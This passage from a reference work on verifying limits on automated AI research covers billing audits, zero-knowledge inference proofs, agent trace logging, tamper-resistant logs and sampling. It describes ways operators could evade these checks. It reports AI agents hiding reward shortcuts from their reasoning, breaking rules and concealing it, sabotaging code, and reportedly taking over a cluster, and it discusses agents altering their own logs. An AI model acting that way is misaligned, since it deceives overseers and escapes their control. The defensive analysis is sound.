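Commercial billing already has a version of this problem. Companies charge customers for each token, including tokens in the model's reasoning that customers often can't see. Researchers have proposed several ways to audit these bills. In *Token Inflation* (May 2026), Hoque, Zhang and colleagues took the part of a dishonest provider and tested three of these methods.

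| Audit | What the auditor checks | Average inflation without detection |
|---|---|---|
| CoIn | Whether samples of the hidden reasoning resemble the rest of it and the answer | Up to 1,469% |
| PALACE | Whether the token count fits a prediction based on the question and answer | 247%, when the provider had corrupted the auditor's training data |
| A statistical test | Whether the counts add up over many requests, when the reasoning is visible | 50.85% |

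At 1,469% inflation, a customer who owed $100 would be billed about $1,569. The provider achieved this against CoIn by submitting the same honest reasoning repeatedly. When the auditor rejected exact copies, the provider changed them slightly and still achieved 687% inflation. The 50.85% result is in some ways more troubling, because the customer could read all the reasoning. The same text can be split into tokens in more than one way, so the customer can't determine the token count from the text alone. The provider also offset large overcharges on some requests with tiny undercharges on the others, so the statistical test didn't flag the overcharging.

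CoIn's failure also shows that committing to a text doesn't prove a model wrote it. The provider had to commit to its reasoning text before the audit, which only stopped it from changing the text afterward. In the same way, a developer could invent a customer's conversation, hash it and send the hash to a verifier on time.

Inflated token counts could greatly help a developer evade a cap on capabilities research. Suppose the verifier estimates the computing used for customers from the number of tokens served. If the developer reported 1,569 tokens for every 100 it produced, about 94% of the computing it attributed to customers could have gone to research. The chips would have been busy for the reported hours, so their power readings wouldn't contradict the total. A classifier might detect research that involved training, but research that consisted of inference would be harder to spot.

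A verifier under an agreement could do better than these auditors, who had no access to the provider's buildings. It could also keep more of its method secret. When the CoIn auditor chose its scoring model only after the provider had committed to the text, the share of fabricated passages that passed fell from 73% to at most 28%. Hoque and colleagues tested only three audits and don't claim that a robust audit is impossible.

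They also consider a small protected program that counts tokens and signs a receipt, much like a signed meter in an accelerator. It would verify how many tokens a visible answer contains, but a provider could feed it invented reasoning and get a valid receipt. They conclude that the count of hidden reasoning tokens must be tied to the model's actual computation through attestation, a cryptographic proof, or a trusted third party that repeats the work.

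### Proving which model answered

On November 2, 2026, Anthropic published FlashProve, a prototype that can produce such a cryptographic proof. It uses a zkSNARK, a short proof that somebody did a calculation correctly. The proof reveals nothing about the secret numbers in the calculation, which here are the model's weights.

According to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026), the provider commits to each model's weights once, which takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. The proof that those weights answered a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes. Anyone with an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds, without a GPU or the weights.

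Unlike attestation, a proof doesn't require the verifier to trust the chip, which is a big advantage for rival states. A Chinese verifier could use a computer built in China to check a proof made on an Nvidia GPU. The proof could also distinguish a permitted model from a retrained copy with the same architecture, which power readings probably can't do.

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of them active for each token. When handling 24 requests together, FlashProve proved about 110 tokens a second on one H100, or 1,000 tokens in about nine seconds. The only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. FlashProve was therefore more than 5,000 times faster, though the hardware may have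 differed.

Proving an answer still takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as producing it. That is a great improvement since February, when *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) described state-of-the-art proofs as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference. But a company that used 10,000 GPUs to serve models would need another 700,000 to 950,000 to prove every answer.

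A verifier could ask for proofs of a random sample instead. FlashProve makes its proofs after the model has answered, so the operator could commit to its log before learning which calls it had to prove. Proving one call in 1,000 would add about 7% to 9.5% to the GPU time. If 1% of the entries named the wrong model, a random sample of 500 would have a better than 99% chance of including at least one.

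This wouldn't yet work for research agents. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) gives the limit as 1,024 tokens per request, and the prompt in call 212 has 212,000 tokens. An agent's instructions alone could exceed the limit.

The software also needs more checking before anyone relies on it in a treaty. Claude helped build FlashProve, and because Claude's choices can be hard to audit, Anthropic's team wrote machine-checked proofs of the software's main security guarantees. But according to Pogorelec, the team doesn't promise that the paper, the formal proofs and the running code all describe exactly the same system. The code is public, so governments can inspect it. Anthropic fairly calls the work "intermediate progress".

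Checking a proof could also expose a user's private text. FlashProve hides the weights from the person checking the proof, but that person needs the question and the answer. The checker is normally the user, who already has both, but a foreign verifier would have to be shown them to check call 212. The check could run on the isolated computers that inspect tapped traffic, so that only the result left the room.

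Developers have their own reasons to want proofs of which model version is running. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report published by the research group FAR.AI, describes such proofs as commercially useful and apparently feasible with current methods. They would let an auditor confirm that customers are getting the model that outsiders tested, and help a developer detect tampering by its own staff. An agreement may therefore be able to use tools that companies build for other purposes.

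Until the proofs take less computation, rerunning sampled requests on trusted computers is probably the better choice, since a rerun takes about as much computation as the original answer. *TOPLOC* could reduce this further by recording small fingerprints of a model's internal calculations, which another party can check with a fraction of the original computation. But the checker needs the model's weights, so the operator would have to give the checker access to the isolated computers.

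Proofs and reruns cover only calls that the operator has declared, so Lui pairs them with measures to account for undeclared computation. Proofs and reruns also don't check the purpose of a call, so the verifier would still have to read call 212 to learn that it was about an optimizer.

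## Logging in the agent software

The gateway's log contains the model's request to submit job 55120, but a program in the agent software, or orchestration layer, carries it out. The agent software's records contain the most direct statements of what an experiment was for. They are also among the easiest to falsify, because the developer runs the software and the agents work inside it.

### What the software holds

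For the optimizer test, the agent software would typically hold:

- the task, and the person or agent that assigned it
- the agent's plan, including experiments that it considered and dropped
- each tool call and its result, such as a command to submit opt-test.sh and the job number that came back
- the files that the agent changed, such as train.py
- any further agents, and which agent or person started them

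Some of this text also passes through the gateway because the agent's program puts it into prompts, but there it may be one sentence among 212,000 tokens. The agent software can store it in separate fields, which are much easier to search.

### A trace of the optimizer test

Software can record an agent's work as a trace, which is a tree of timed steps. Each step has a name, a start time, an end time, its own ID and the ID of the step that caused it. All the steps in one tree share a trace ID. Engineers originally used traces to find out which of the many programs handling a request had slowed it down. Agents also divide work among many programs, so the same format suits them.

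OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common names for these steps so that one company's tools can read another's traces. Here is part of an invented trace that uses these names. The agent decides what to do in the "plan" step and calls a model in the "chat" step.

| Step | Caused by | Name | Started | Lasted | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | invoke_agent planner-4 | Monday 07:12 | 62 hours | Task from a researcher: reduce the memory that training needs |
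| 2 | 1 | invoke_agent agent-17 | Monday 07:15 | 61 hours | Task from planner-4: find an optimizer that uses less memory |
| 3 | 2 | plan | Monday 07:16 | 2 minutes | Task 3391: find out whether optimizer B beats optimizer A, in 12 jobs |
| 4 | 2 | chat model-m | Tuesday 13:58:10 | 38 seconds | Call 212: rewrite the update rule to use less memory |
| 5 | 2 | execute_tool save_file | Tuesday 13:58:49 | Under a second | New version of train.py |
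| 6 | 2 | execute_tool submit_job | Tuesday 13:59:02 | 1 second | opt-test.sh, accepted as job 55120 |

An auditor can start at job 55120 and follow the second column back to the researcher, who asked for lower memory use and never mentioned optimizers. One agent chose that subject and another designed the experiments. A verifier would need to know this under a ban on agents doing optimizer research.

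OpenTelemetry's software normally sends a step to the log only when the step ends, so the first two rows would not arrive until Wednesday evening. If the server crashed on Wednesday morning, or somebody killed the agent's program, those rows might never arrive, and the log would contain hundreds of steps with no record of what caused them. An agreement should require one entry when a step starts and another when it ends.

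The naming conventions are also unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026, and that they were still in development and had no official release as of August 21. The database company Greptime (2026) lists five successive versions of the conventions that changed something about generative AI. The last of these, v1.41, added a step for starting a whole workflow and distinguished remote agents from agents that run inside the caller's program. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* tells makers of older tools to keep using the old names by default. An auditor could therefore find the same kind of step under different names in one data center, so an agreement would have to specify a version.

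Enough companies already use the format that a verifier wouldn't have to invent one. According to OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, Microsoft's VS Code Copilot produces traces for every interaction with an agent, OpenAI's Codex exports log entries for tool calls and sessions, and Claude Code has traces in beta. Smith's *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic began a public beta that lets customers export traces of agents on its platform. These are commercial products, though, and a developer's own research agents may run on in-house software with a different log.

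A trace with the default settings would also contain much less information than the invented one. When an agent is started, the only fields the conventions always require are the type of operation and the name of the model's provider. Prompts, answers and the agent's instructions are optional because they are likely to contain private information, and OpenTelemetry lets tools filter or shorten them. By default, the entry for call 212 might show only that agent 17 used model M for 38 seconds, with 212,000 tokens in and 700 out. An agreement would have to make the optional fields compulsory.

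### Aims, links and approvals

The job scheduler lists the seventh job as "opt-test-07". The agent software's entry for the task contains a full sentence about what the agent was trying to find out. That entry applies to all 12 jobs, so an auditor checking a cap on capabilities research can classify one task instead of 12 jobs.

The trace can also show why one experiment followed another. Suppose the sixth job shows that optimizer B becomes unstable late in training. The agent reads that result, asks the model for a new update rule in call 212 and submits the seventh job. The trace records these events in order under one task. Without it, the auditor would have to reconstruct the order from timestamps, file versions and the text of many calls.

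The agent software's log may be the only record of human approvals. Agent software can stop before an expensive action and wait for a person to click "approve" on a web page. The click doesn't have to pass through the gateway, and the scheduler receives only the finished job. Approvals would be very important if a treaty counted any experiment that a person had approved as human research. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on that model, finds that AI is automating some components of the company's AI research but that humans remain involved.

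The conventions' fields for starting an agent don't include the name of an approver, so an agreement would have to add that field. The entry should also include the time of approval and exactly what the approver saw. If a researcher approved all 12 jobs within a minute, an auditor could reasonably doubt that the researcher had read them.

### Work that the trace leaves out

The trace covers an agent's use of its tools, but it may not cover what happens afterward. Suppose agent 17 writes a script called sweep.py that trains 200 small models, one after another, on a single server. The trace would contain one step for starting the script and nothing about the 200 experiments. If the agent set a timer to start the script overnight, the trace would include setting the timer but not the run. Bao and colleagues point out that logging tools at this level record only what the agent software reports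 to them, which is one reason AgentLoupe puts its labels in the kernel.

Each program can partly solve this problem by passing the trace ID to any program it starts. OpenTelemetry's *Environment Variables as Context Propagation Carriers* describes a way to do this with environment variables, which are named settings that a program receives when it starts. The new program reads the ID and attaches it to its own steps. Slurm normally copies the submitter's environment variables to the job, so the ID could reach all eight servers that run job 55120.

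Other systems may lose the ID on the way. GitLab's *W3C Trace Context (TRACEPARENT) Propagation to CI Jobs*, a plan to fix this on its platform for storing and testing code, explains that automated jobs there received no trace ID. Even when one series of jobs started another, the two appeared as unrelated traces. The new program can also ignore the ID or replace it with a different one, so a missing ID could result from carelessness or an attempt to hide something.

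Agents also continue one another's work through shared files or a shared memory. Agent 17 might write in a file that optimizer B works better with a lower learning rate, and agent 31 might read this a week later and run six more experiments. Those experiments would form a new trace with no link to agent 17's. The agent software could log a hash of every file that an agent reads or writes, so that an auditor could match the file agent 17 wrote to the one agent 31 read. The hashes wouldn't match if a program that isn't logged had edited the file in the meantime.

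A developer may also build its agents with several frameworks, which are packages of ready-made agent software. Splunk, which sells monitoring tools, explains in its documentation that agents on different frameworks can appear in one trace if the first agent sends the trace ID with its request to the second. Without the ID, an auditor would get two traces and might not notice that one agent had been working for the other.

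Some frameworks don't produce traces in the standard format until engineers add code for it. According to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026), this takes substantial engineering time for each new framework, and the code needs maintenance as the framework changes. The project has been testing whether a team of agents can do much of the work, with engineers reviewing the plan and the finished code. That seems reasonable for an ordinary company, but under an agreement, a verifier should inspect the code with particular care because agents would have written the code that records what agents do.

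The trace leaves out whatever people do away from the software. Two researchers might decide over lunch to test optimizer B and then submit the job by hand. A researcher could also copy an agent's design and submit it as their own. Neither job would appear in the agent's trace, but in the second case the trace would contain a detailed plan for an experiment the agent never ran. An auditor could search for such plans and check whether a person had submitted similar code soon afterward.

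### How an unaltered trace can mislead

A trace can be complete and unedited and still give a false account of an experiment, because its most useful fields contain statements that somebody wrote. For example, a developer could tell planner-4 that it needs a cheaper way to train a misuse classifier when it really wants a better optimizer for its next big model. The planner would pass the false aim on to agent 17, which would copy it into task 3391. No agent would have lied, but the task, the plan and the final report would all repeat the developer's false statement, so their agreement would prove very little.

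The agents' own words can be unreliable too, including the written reasoning that an auditor would naturally search for signs of forbidden research. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon warns about this. It describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means getting a good score without doing the task properly, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't work.

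The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the beginning of training to 36.4% by the end. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further results showing that words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves became 26% more common. The model had learned to write about shortcuts less often, but not to avoid them. In a similar run where the training process could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change.

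This evidence comes from one small run, and the model still mentioned almost two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end. Reading the reasoning is therefore well worth an auditor's time. But if an agent's reasoning never mentions forbidden research, an auditor can't conclude that the agent did none.

An agreement could create the same pressure by accident. If a compliance monitor reads the agents' reasoning, and the developer penalizes agents during training whenever the monitor flags them, the agents might learn to do the same research without writing the words that trigger a flag. An agreement should therefore forbid developers from penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning. A verifier could check the training code for such penalties if the scheduler kept copies of the code.

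The reliability of written reasoning also varies between models. Cheng writes that Gemini 3.1 Pro can control what it writes in its reasoning well, and that nobody knew this when the model came out because the relevant test didn't exist yet. A verifier who had studied one model's reasoning would have to repeat that work for the next model.

An agent's final report probably deserves even less trust than its reasoning. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes an agent based on an older model that recognized a rule in its instructions, broke it anyway and hid this from the user, all of which was visible in its reasoning. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) presents case studies of newer frontier models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud or mislabeled things while working as agents. An agent that records the purpose of its own jobs could mislabel them too.

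So an auditor needs the model's reasoning as well as the report, but a trace may not contain the reasoning, since OpenTelemetry's conventions make it optional to record even the model's answers. The operator could keep the reasoning with the records of model calls and link it to the trace by the step's ID.

### Tampering by the operator

A developer can falsify the record by discarding selected traces. Traces take up storage, so companies often keep only a sample of them. OpenTelemetry's conventions list fields that are useful for choosing the sample, including the model's name. A developer could discard every trace that involved model M and describe this as a way to save money. An agreement should forbid sampling for research agents and require the operator to declare any filter on the traces.

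The developer could also run a second copy of the agent software with logging switched off, or write false entries from the start. Commitments wouldn't prevent either. A verifier could inspect the agent software and use attestation to check that the approved version is running. But developers may well change their agent software every day, and the verifier would have to approve each change or accept that its inspection was out of date.

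### Keeping the log away from the agents

An honest operator also has to protect the log from its own agents. According to IFP, unreleased OpenAI models took over one of the company's computing clusters in July 2026. Agents must therefore have no write access to their own records. This is hard to ensure because an agent often runs under the same account as the program that logs it. Exporting the log also depends on a few settings, which an agent with command-line access may be able to change.

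The safest arrangement is probably to separate the agent, its tools and the log. In the optimizer test, it could work like this:

1. Agent 17 asks a separate tool program to submit job 55120. The tool program runs on another machine, under an account that agents can't use.
2. The tool program sends an entry to a log server, with the agent's ID and the exact command.
3. The log server adds the time, a sequence number and the hash of the previous entry, stores the result and confirms that it has done so.
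4. The tool program submits the job only after it receives the confirmation.

The log server uses append-only storage, which accepts new entries but doesn't let the tool program or the agents change or delete old ones. An agent that later took over its own server could stop sending requests, but it couldn't erase the records of requests it had already made. Each entry contains the previous entry's hash, so changing one entry would mean changing all the later ones. An auditor could detect this by comparing the newest hash with a copy the verifier already held.

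The delay would be tiny compared with a five-hour job. A more serious problem is that a broken log server would stop all the agents from using their tools, so the operator would need at least one spare log server. The operator would also have to keep maintenance agents off the log servers, even if agents looked after every other machine in the building.

Append-only storage can cause trouble when the operator has to delete something from the log, such as a password or a customer's medical details. The operator could encrypt the text of each entry with a separate key and store the keys elsewhere. If it destroyed one key, nobody could read that entry's text again, but the entry and its hash would remain, and a verifier could ask why the key was gone. The operator could abuse this to hide evidence, so the agreement would have to limit the permitted reasons for destroying a key.

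Append-only storage protects false entries as well as true ones, and it can't add entries that were never made. If agent 17 can run its own programs on a server with accelerators, it can run sweep.py there without making another request to the tool program, and the log server will have no record of the 200 experiments. The operator could give agents servers without accelerators so that they have to request every experiment, but this would slow down debugging.

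The operator still owns the log server, so its administrators could replace the whole store with a false copy. The verifier could detect this only by checking the store against hashes it already held. A second copy of the agent software that never contacted the log server would leave no record in the store. To detect it, a verifier would have to look for model calls and jobs with no matching trace.

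## Combining layers and testing the design

No layer does well on all five questions about a logging point, so a verifier needs to combine several layers. The scores in this table are this reference's own judgment, made on the assumption that the developer, the cloud provider and their government may be cheating together, and that inspectors guard any device the verifier installs.

| Layer | Hard to alter | Hard to bypass | Easy to inspect | Reveals the activity | Outside the operator's control |
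|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator firmware | Fair: the maker signs the firmware, but server software can change today's readings | Good: no experiment runs without a chip | Poor: complex and secret design | Poor: how busy, never why | Poor: the maker may follow the same government's orders |
| Verifier's power sensor | Good: the verifier keeps the readings | Good: no chip runs without current | Good: a coil and a simple recorder | Poor: training or inference at best | Good: the verifier owns it |
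| Management controller and network card | Poor: the owner's staff can change settings and firmware | Fair: the card misses work inside one server | Poor: large programs with frequent flaws | Poor: power and traffic volumes | Poor: data center staff run both |
| Verifier's network tap | Good: the verifier holds the hashes | Fair: it misses work that stays behind the tap | Good: a glass splitter and simple circuits | Good: text and code, after an inspection | Good: the verifier supplies the recorder |
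| Hypervisor and operating system | Poor: an administrator can switch the log off | Fair: a technician can start a different system | Poor: tens of millions of lines of code | Fair: programs, users and files | Poor: the operator runs the servers |
| Job scheduler | Poor: administrators can edit finished jobs | Fair: staff can start work by hand | Fair: Slurm's code is public but long | Fair: who, when and how much, under any name | Poor: the developer usually runs it |
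| Inference gateway | Poor: the developer can invent conversations | Fair: it misses local model servers and rollouts | Poor: in-house software | Good: ideas, code and results in words | Poor: except for sales through another company |
| Agent software | Poor: the developer can write false entries | Poor: one script can run 200 unlogged experiments | Poor: it may change every day | Good: aims, links and approvals | Poor: the developer runs it |

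Adding up the scores in a row would be a mistake, because an operator needs only one weakness to avoid being logged. The tap has the best scores, but it misses any experiment that never crosses the cable.

The software layers also differ in how they capture records. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) distinguishes logging code built into an agent's software from interception at the boundary between components. Interception is usually better for a verifier because an agent can't skip it as easily. But at the inference gateway, the developer owns both sides of the boundary, so interception there protects against the developer's agents but not against the developer.

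### Pairing a record of meaning with one that is hard to alter

Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that all verification tools are imperfect and often have to be combined to cover one another's weaknesses. For logging, the most useful combination is a record that explains an activity and another that the operator can't secretly alter. For example, an agent's task entry explains why 64 chips ran for five hours, and the verifier's power sensors confirm that they ran. The records need shared identifiers so that the verifier can tell they describe the same event.

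| Identifier | Records it connects | Value in the optimizer test |
|---|---|---|
| Job number | Agent software and job scheduler | 55120 |
| Accelerator serial number and time window | Scheduler, chip log and power sensor | 64 chips, including number 417, from 14:00 to 19:00 |
| Request number | Agent software, gateway and the tap's manifest | Call 212 |
| Code hash | Agent software, scheduler and files rebuilt from tapped traffic | Hash of the seventh version of train.py |

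Some of these links take extra work. The scheduler's log names servers, not individual chips, so the operator must also keep a dated inventory of which chip is in which server. Technicians often replace broken chips, so inspectors would need to check the inventory against the actual machines.

The tap's hashes are also not enough on their own. The tap hashes batches of packets, so the isolated computers have to rebuild train.py and hash it again before anyone can compare it with the scheduler's hash. The tap also sends no timestamps, because the last digits of a timestamp could carry a hidden message. Under the design in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, the operator and the verifier each record when a hash arrives. The operator then writes two manifests. One gives the verifier broad labels, for example that certain hashes cover a model's answer. The other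 contains the tokens themselves, and only the isolated computers read it.

Researchers already keep some of these records for their own reasons. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), an autonomous research agent commits its plans before running the experiments that use them. Its append-only records include a list of file hashes and every model call, with the request, response and cost. A single command regenerates the reported numbers without calling an AI model.

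That is close to what a verifier would want from the agent software. However, the project ran all its local computing on one MacBook and used language models as hosted services. Its experiments would not have appeared in a data center's scheduler, and the model companies would have logged its model calls as ordinary customer traffic.

### Following the optimizer test through the records

An auditor who starts with the agent's task could check one of its 12 jobs like this:

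1. Task 3391 in the agent software has the aim of comparing two optimizers, and it lists 12 jobs and 400 model calls.
2. The scheduler's entry for job 55120 gives eight servers, a period from 14:00 to 19:00 and a code hash.
3. The inventory gives the serial numbers of the 64 chips in those servers.
4. The power sensors on those chips show five hours of training, with idle periods before and after.
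5. The manifest assigns some of the tap's hashes to call 212, which the agent made about two minutes before the job started.
6. On the isolated computers, the answer in call 212 contains the same train.py that the scheduler hashed.

If all this matches, the auditor has good evidence that an agent designed an optimizer experiment and used 320 chip-hours on it. If such research were banned, the operator would have a motive to falsify some of this evidence.

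**A false label.** Suppose the operator falsely records job 55120 as tuning a model for customer support and writes the same purpose in the task and the scheduler. The power readings will be consistent with that label, but the code and the text of call 212 will not. The operator could cut the link to call 212 and assign that call to another task, but the auditor would then have a file of new optimizer code that no recorded agent had written. The operator's best excuse would be that a researcher typed it by hand. That excuse would fail under a cap on capabilities research, which also covers human work, but it might work under a ban that applies only to agents.

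**A missing job.** If the operator deletes the scheduler's entry, 64 chips will have trained for five hours with no recorded job. Software can find this by subtraction, without anyone reading code. A cleverer operator would keep the scheduler's total correct by adding the 64 chips to a permitted job, which would then appear to have used more chips than it needed. According to Baker and colleagues, the signs of this padding are that the declared work looks unnecessarily slow, the chips draw more power than it requires, or their electrical pattern is wrong. These signs are clear for a large violation, but the operator could probably blame an extra 320 chip-hours on an inefficient program.

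Suppose model call 212 was never logged. If the call crossed a tap, the verifier has hashes that match no entry in the manifest. If it didn't, the evidence is weaker, because the call took only 38 seconds, far too little computing to notice in a total. But call 213 normally repeats the text of call 212, and train.py changed between the sixth job and the seventh with no recorded reason. To remove every trace, an operator would have to rewrite the rest of the conversation before committing to it.

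### How many records to check

Software can compare job numbers, times and power readings for every record. Reruns and close reading take more computing, so the verifier would do those for a random sample. If a fraction f of the records is false and the verifier checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

The chance that one check picks a true record is (1 − f), so the chance that all n checks do is (1 − f)ⁿ. If 1% of records are false, 300 checks have a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one false record, and 100 checks have a 63% chance. If only 0.1% are false, the verifier needs 3,000 checks to reach 95%.

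The formula doesn't depend on the size of the data center, so 300 checks are as informative about a billion records as about a million. This makes sampling attractive for large data centers.

The formula assumes that a check detects any false record it examines. If the inspection software detects only half of them, the effective fraction falls to 0.5%, and 300 checks succeed 78% of the time. The verifier would need about 600 checks to get back to 95%. If the operator can disguise false records so that the software never detects them, adding checks will not help.

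Sampling also works much better against widespread cheating than against a single experiment. In the system overview's example, 200,000 GPUs answer 17 billion requests a day. If the agent's 400 calls were the only false records among them, 300 random checks would have about a 1 in 140,000 chance of finding one. The verifier would do better to sample jobs and follow their links to the calls. On a cluster with 28,000 jobs a week, like the one in *BootSeer*, 300 checks would have a 12% chance of including at least one of the agent's 12 jobs.

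A 12% chance may be enough to deter an operator. Cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from getting caught, exceeds the expected gain. The chance also accumulates over time, so an operator who ran 12 hidden jobs every week would have a 79% chance of being checked at least once within 12 weeks. But a research program made up entirely of model calls would leave no jobs to sample.

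Sampling may be unnecessary for code. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, proposes that an AI system screen all production and research code at high-risk organizations and report only findings that matter for compliance. It is realistic for AI to read the code from 28,000 jobs a week. Scher acknowledges that it would be hard to prove that the screening happened every time, and to make sure that nobody has tricked the screening system and that the system isn't sabotaging the inspection.

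### Rival states with inspectors on site

Suppose the United States and China inspect each other's data centers. Each side has to treat the other's companies and government as one operator, so the design has to rest on devices that the verifier supplies:

- taps on the front-end and storage cables of each group of servers
- a power sensor on every accelerator
- commitments to the scheduler, gateway and agent logs, within minutes of each entry
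- isolated computers on site, to open sampled records
- inspectors who guard the devices and check the chips against the inventory

The verifier shouldn't rely on logs from firmware, management controllers and kernels, but it should collect them too, because a cheating operator would have to make them agree with everything else.

Sensors would be the biggest purchase. Baker and colleagues estimate that small error margins may require one sensor or tap for every data center chip, or millions of devices. One sensor per rack would be much cheaper but would miss more activity. If it measured the power of 72 chips to within 5%, a hidden job on three of them could fall within the margin of error.

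In the buildings it covers, this design could support a list of permitted models quite well, since any training would be a violation and the isolated computers could check which model produced an answer. It could support a size limit nearly as well. A cap on capabilities research would be harder to support, and a ban on agents doing specific kinds of research would be the hardest, because a tap can miss both a small experiment and its result.

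The verifier would also have to trust that there are no secret data centers elsewhere, which Scher considers the most difficult challenge for restrictions on research. Scher cites an analysis by Barnett of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half took less computing capacity than eight H100 chips to develop. Eight H100s fit in one server, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

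Much of this design also isn't ready. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data center computing can't be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. On-site inspections are possible now, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, but they take a lot of labor and can't provide continuous monitoring. An agreement signed next year would therefore have to start with inspectors and a simple rule.

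### A developer that rents from an independent provider

Now suppose a domestic law caps capabilities research, and the developer rents whole servers from a cloud provider in which it has no stake and which has no stake in it. This design can use equipment that is already in place:

- the provider's power and network records, and its list of the servers it rented out
- the developer's scheduler, gateway and agent logs
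- commitments to all of these, which both companies send to a regulator
- an outside auditor who joins the records and reads a sample of the code and calls

The auditor should do the joining because the provider may compete with the developer, and shouldn't learn which optimizers it is testing.

The provider's records and the commitments would expose missing jobs and later edits, but only the auditor's reading could expose false labels. Scher describes a similar arrangement, in which companies keep auditable records and hand over whichever ones an inspector requests. This arrangement is easier to accept than daily on-site auditing, but it provides weaker evidence. Inspectors could also compare the records with public information, such as the company's product releases.

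The auditor must still trust mainly that the provider is independent and that the list of providers is complete. A developer could rent a few servers elsewhere through a shell company, or send its research questions to another company's model. The auditor could ask for the developer's bank records to look for payments for outside computing. Scher also suggests that five or more employees from different divisions sign regular statements that no restricted research is going on. This would be cheap, and it might work fairly well under a domestic law with criminal penalties, but Scher expects it to be ineffective against a highly competent adversary.

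The law would also need rules for assigning blame for a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest using reporting duties for this. A provider is likely to notice a violation on its own servers sooner than an outside verifier would, so a provider that reports it is probably innocent, and one that stays silent may be complicit. This seems harsh for the optimizer test, because the provider would have seen eight busy servers, which is normal for servers it rents out.

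### A developer that owns everything

When a developer uses its own chips, building and staff, no outside party observes what it does. Even with perfect commitments, its logs would reveal carelessness by staff and rogue behavior by agents, but not a decision by management to keep two sets of records.

The verifier therefore has to add at least one record of its own. Power sensors are probably the best first choice, because they expose missing jobs without reading the developer's secrets. A tap on the front-end cables would be next. The developer would also have to run agreed versions of its scheduler, gateway and agent software, with attestation at startup, and accept full-time auditors. The auditors have a precedent in the resident inspectors that, according to Scher, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed at every US nuclear power plant since 1978.

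The auditors could do some of their work on the developer's own machines. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a safety test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by AVERI, an institute that develops AI audits. The test ran in an enclave, a protected area of Google's hardware. Attestation let both sides approve the code before AVERI's encrypted prompts and Google's encrypted model weights entered the enclave. Only AVERI could decrypt the results.

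The same method could let an auditor search a developer's model calls for optimizer research without taking the calls out of the building. But it would work only on the calls the developer chose to submit, so the auditor would still need the power sensors to look for chips doing other work.

This design verifies nearly as much as the one for rival states if it includes sensors, taps and resident auditors. Without them, a regulator would have to trust the developer about everything that matters. The strictest audits wouldn't be available soon. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a framework by Brundage and colleagues whose top level includes surprise inspections, destructive tests of sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deception. Brundage and colleagues consider the highest levels "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

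### How this compares with Baker's six layers

Baker and colleagues use "layer" differently, to mean a complete way of verifying an agreement. Each of their six layers therefore has to meet four goals on its own: confirm that declared work is what the operator claims, confirm that it follows the rules, rule out undeclared work in known data centers, and rule out hidden data centers.

| Baker and colleagues' layer | Nearest equivalent among the logging points | Main weakness that they give |
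|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Accelerator firmware | Untrusted suppliers, and flaws that may require new chips |
| Network taps | Verifier's tap | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Verifier's power sensor | Limited precision |
| Whistleblowers | None | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | None | Depends on how well people lie |
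| National intelligence | None | Adversarial, and hard for other countries to check |

The table has no separate row for logs from the scheduler, gateway and agent software. In this scheme, those logs are closer to the operator's declarations, which the six layers exist to check. That is sensible between rival states, but the logs deserve more weight under a domestic law, where most companies are not trying to deceive anyone.

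Their "weak link" rule is useful for all three designs. An operator will cheat wherever detection is least likely, so a design's chance of catching a violation is roughly its chance for the weakest goal. If a design would catch 95% of false labels and 95% of missing jobs but only 10% of hidden data centers, a well-informed cheat faces a 10% risk of being caught. Beyond some point, money is better spent on improving the search for hidden data centers than on improving the tap.

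The layers that rely on people matter most for that search. Scher also expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective ways to find covert projects, and suggests financial rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which has paid whistleblowers over $2 billion since 2010. But automation weakens these layers because fewer people know about each project. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, not including Microsoft's staff, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, but the optimizer test might involve only one researcher.

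One proposal is to train AI systems that work as engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A developer could remove that training, but the staff who removed it would then know something worth reporting.

The biggest difference is scale, since Baker and colleagues designed their layers for far larger projects than the optimizer test. They think chip features and taps might also work for small deployments of advanced models. They think sensors and people probably wouldn't, because small uses fit within a sensor's margin of error and need few accomplices. For an agreement on automated research, it would be safer to count on two or three of the layers than on all six.

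### Planting violations to test the design

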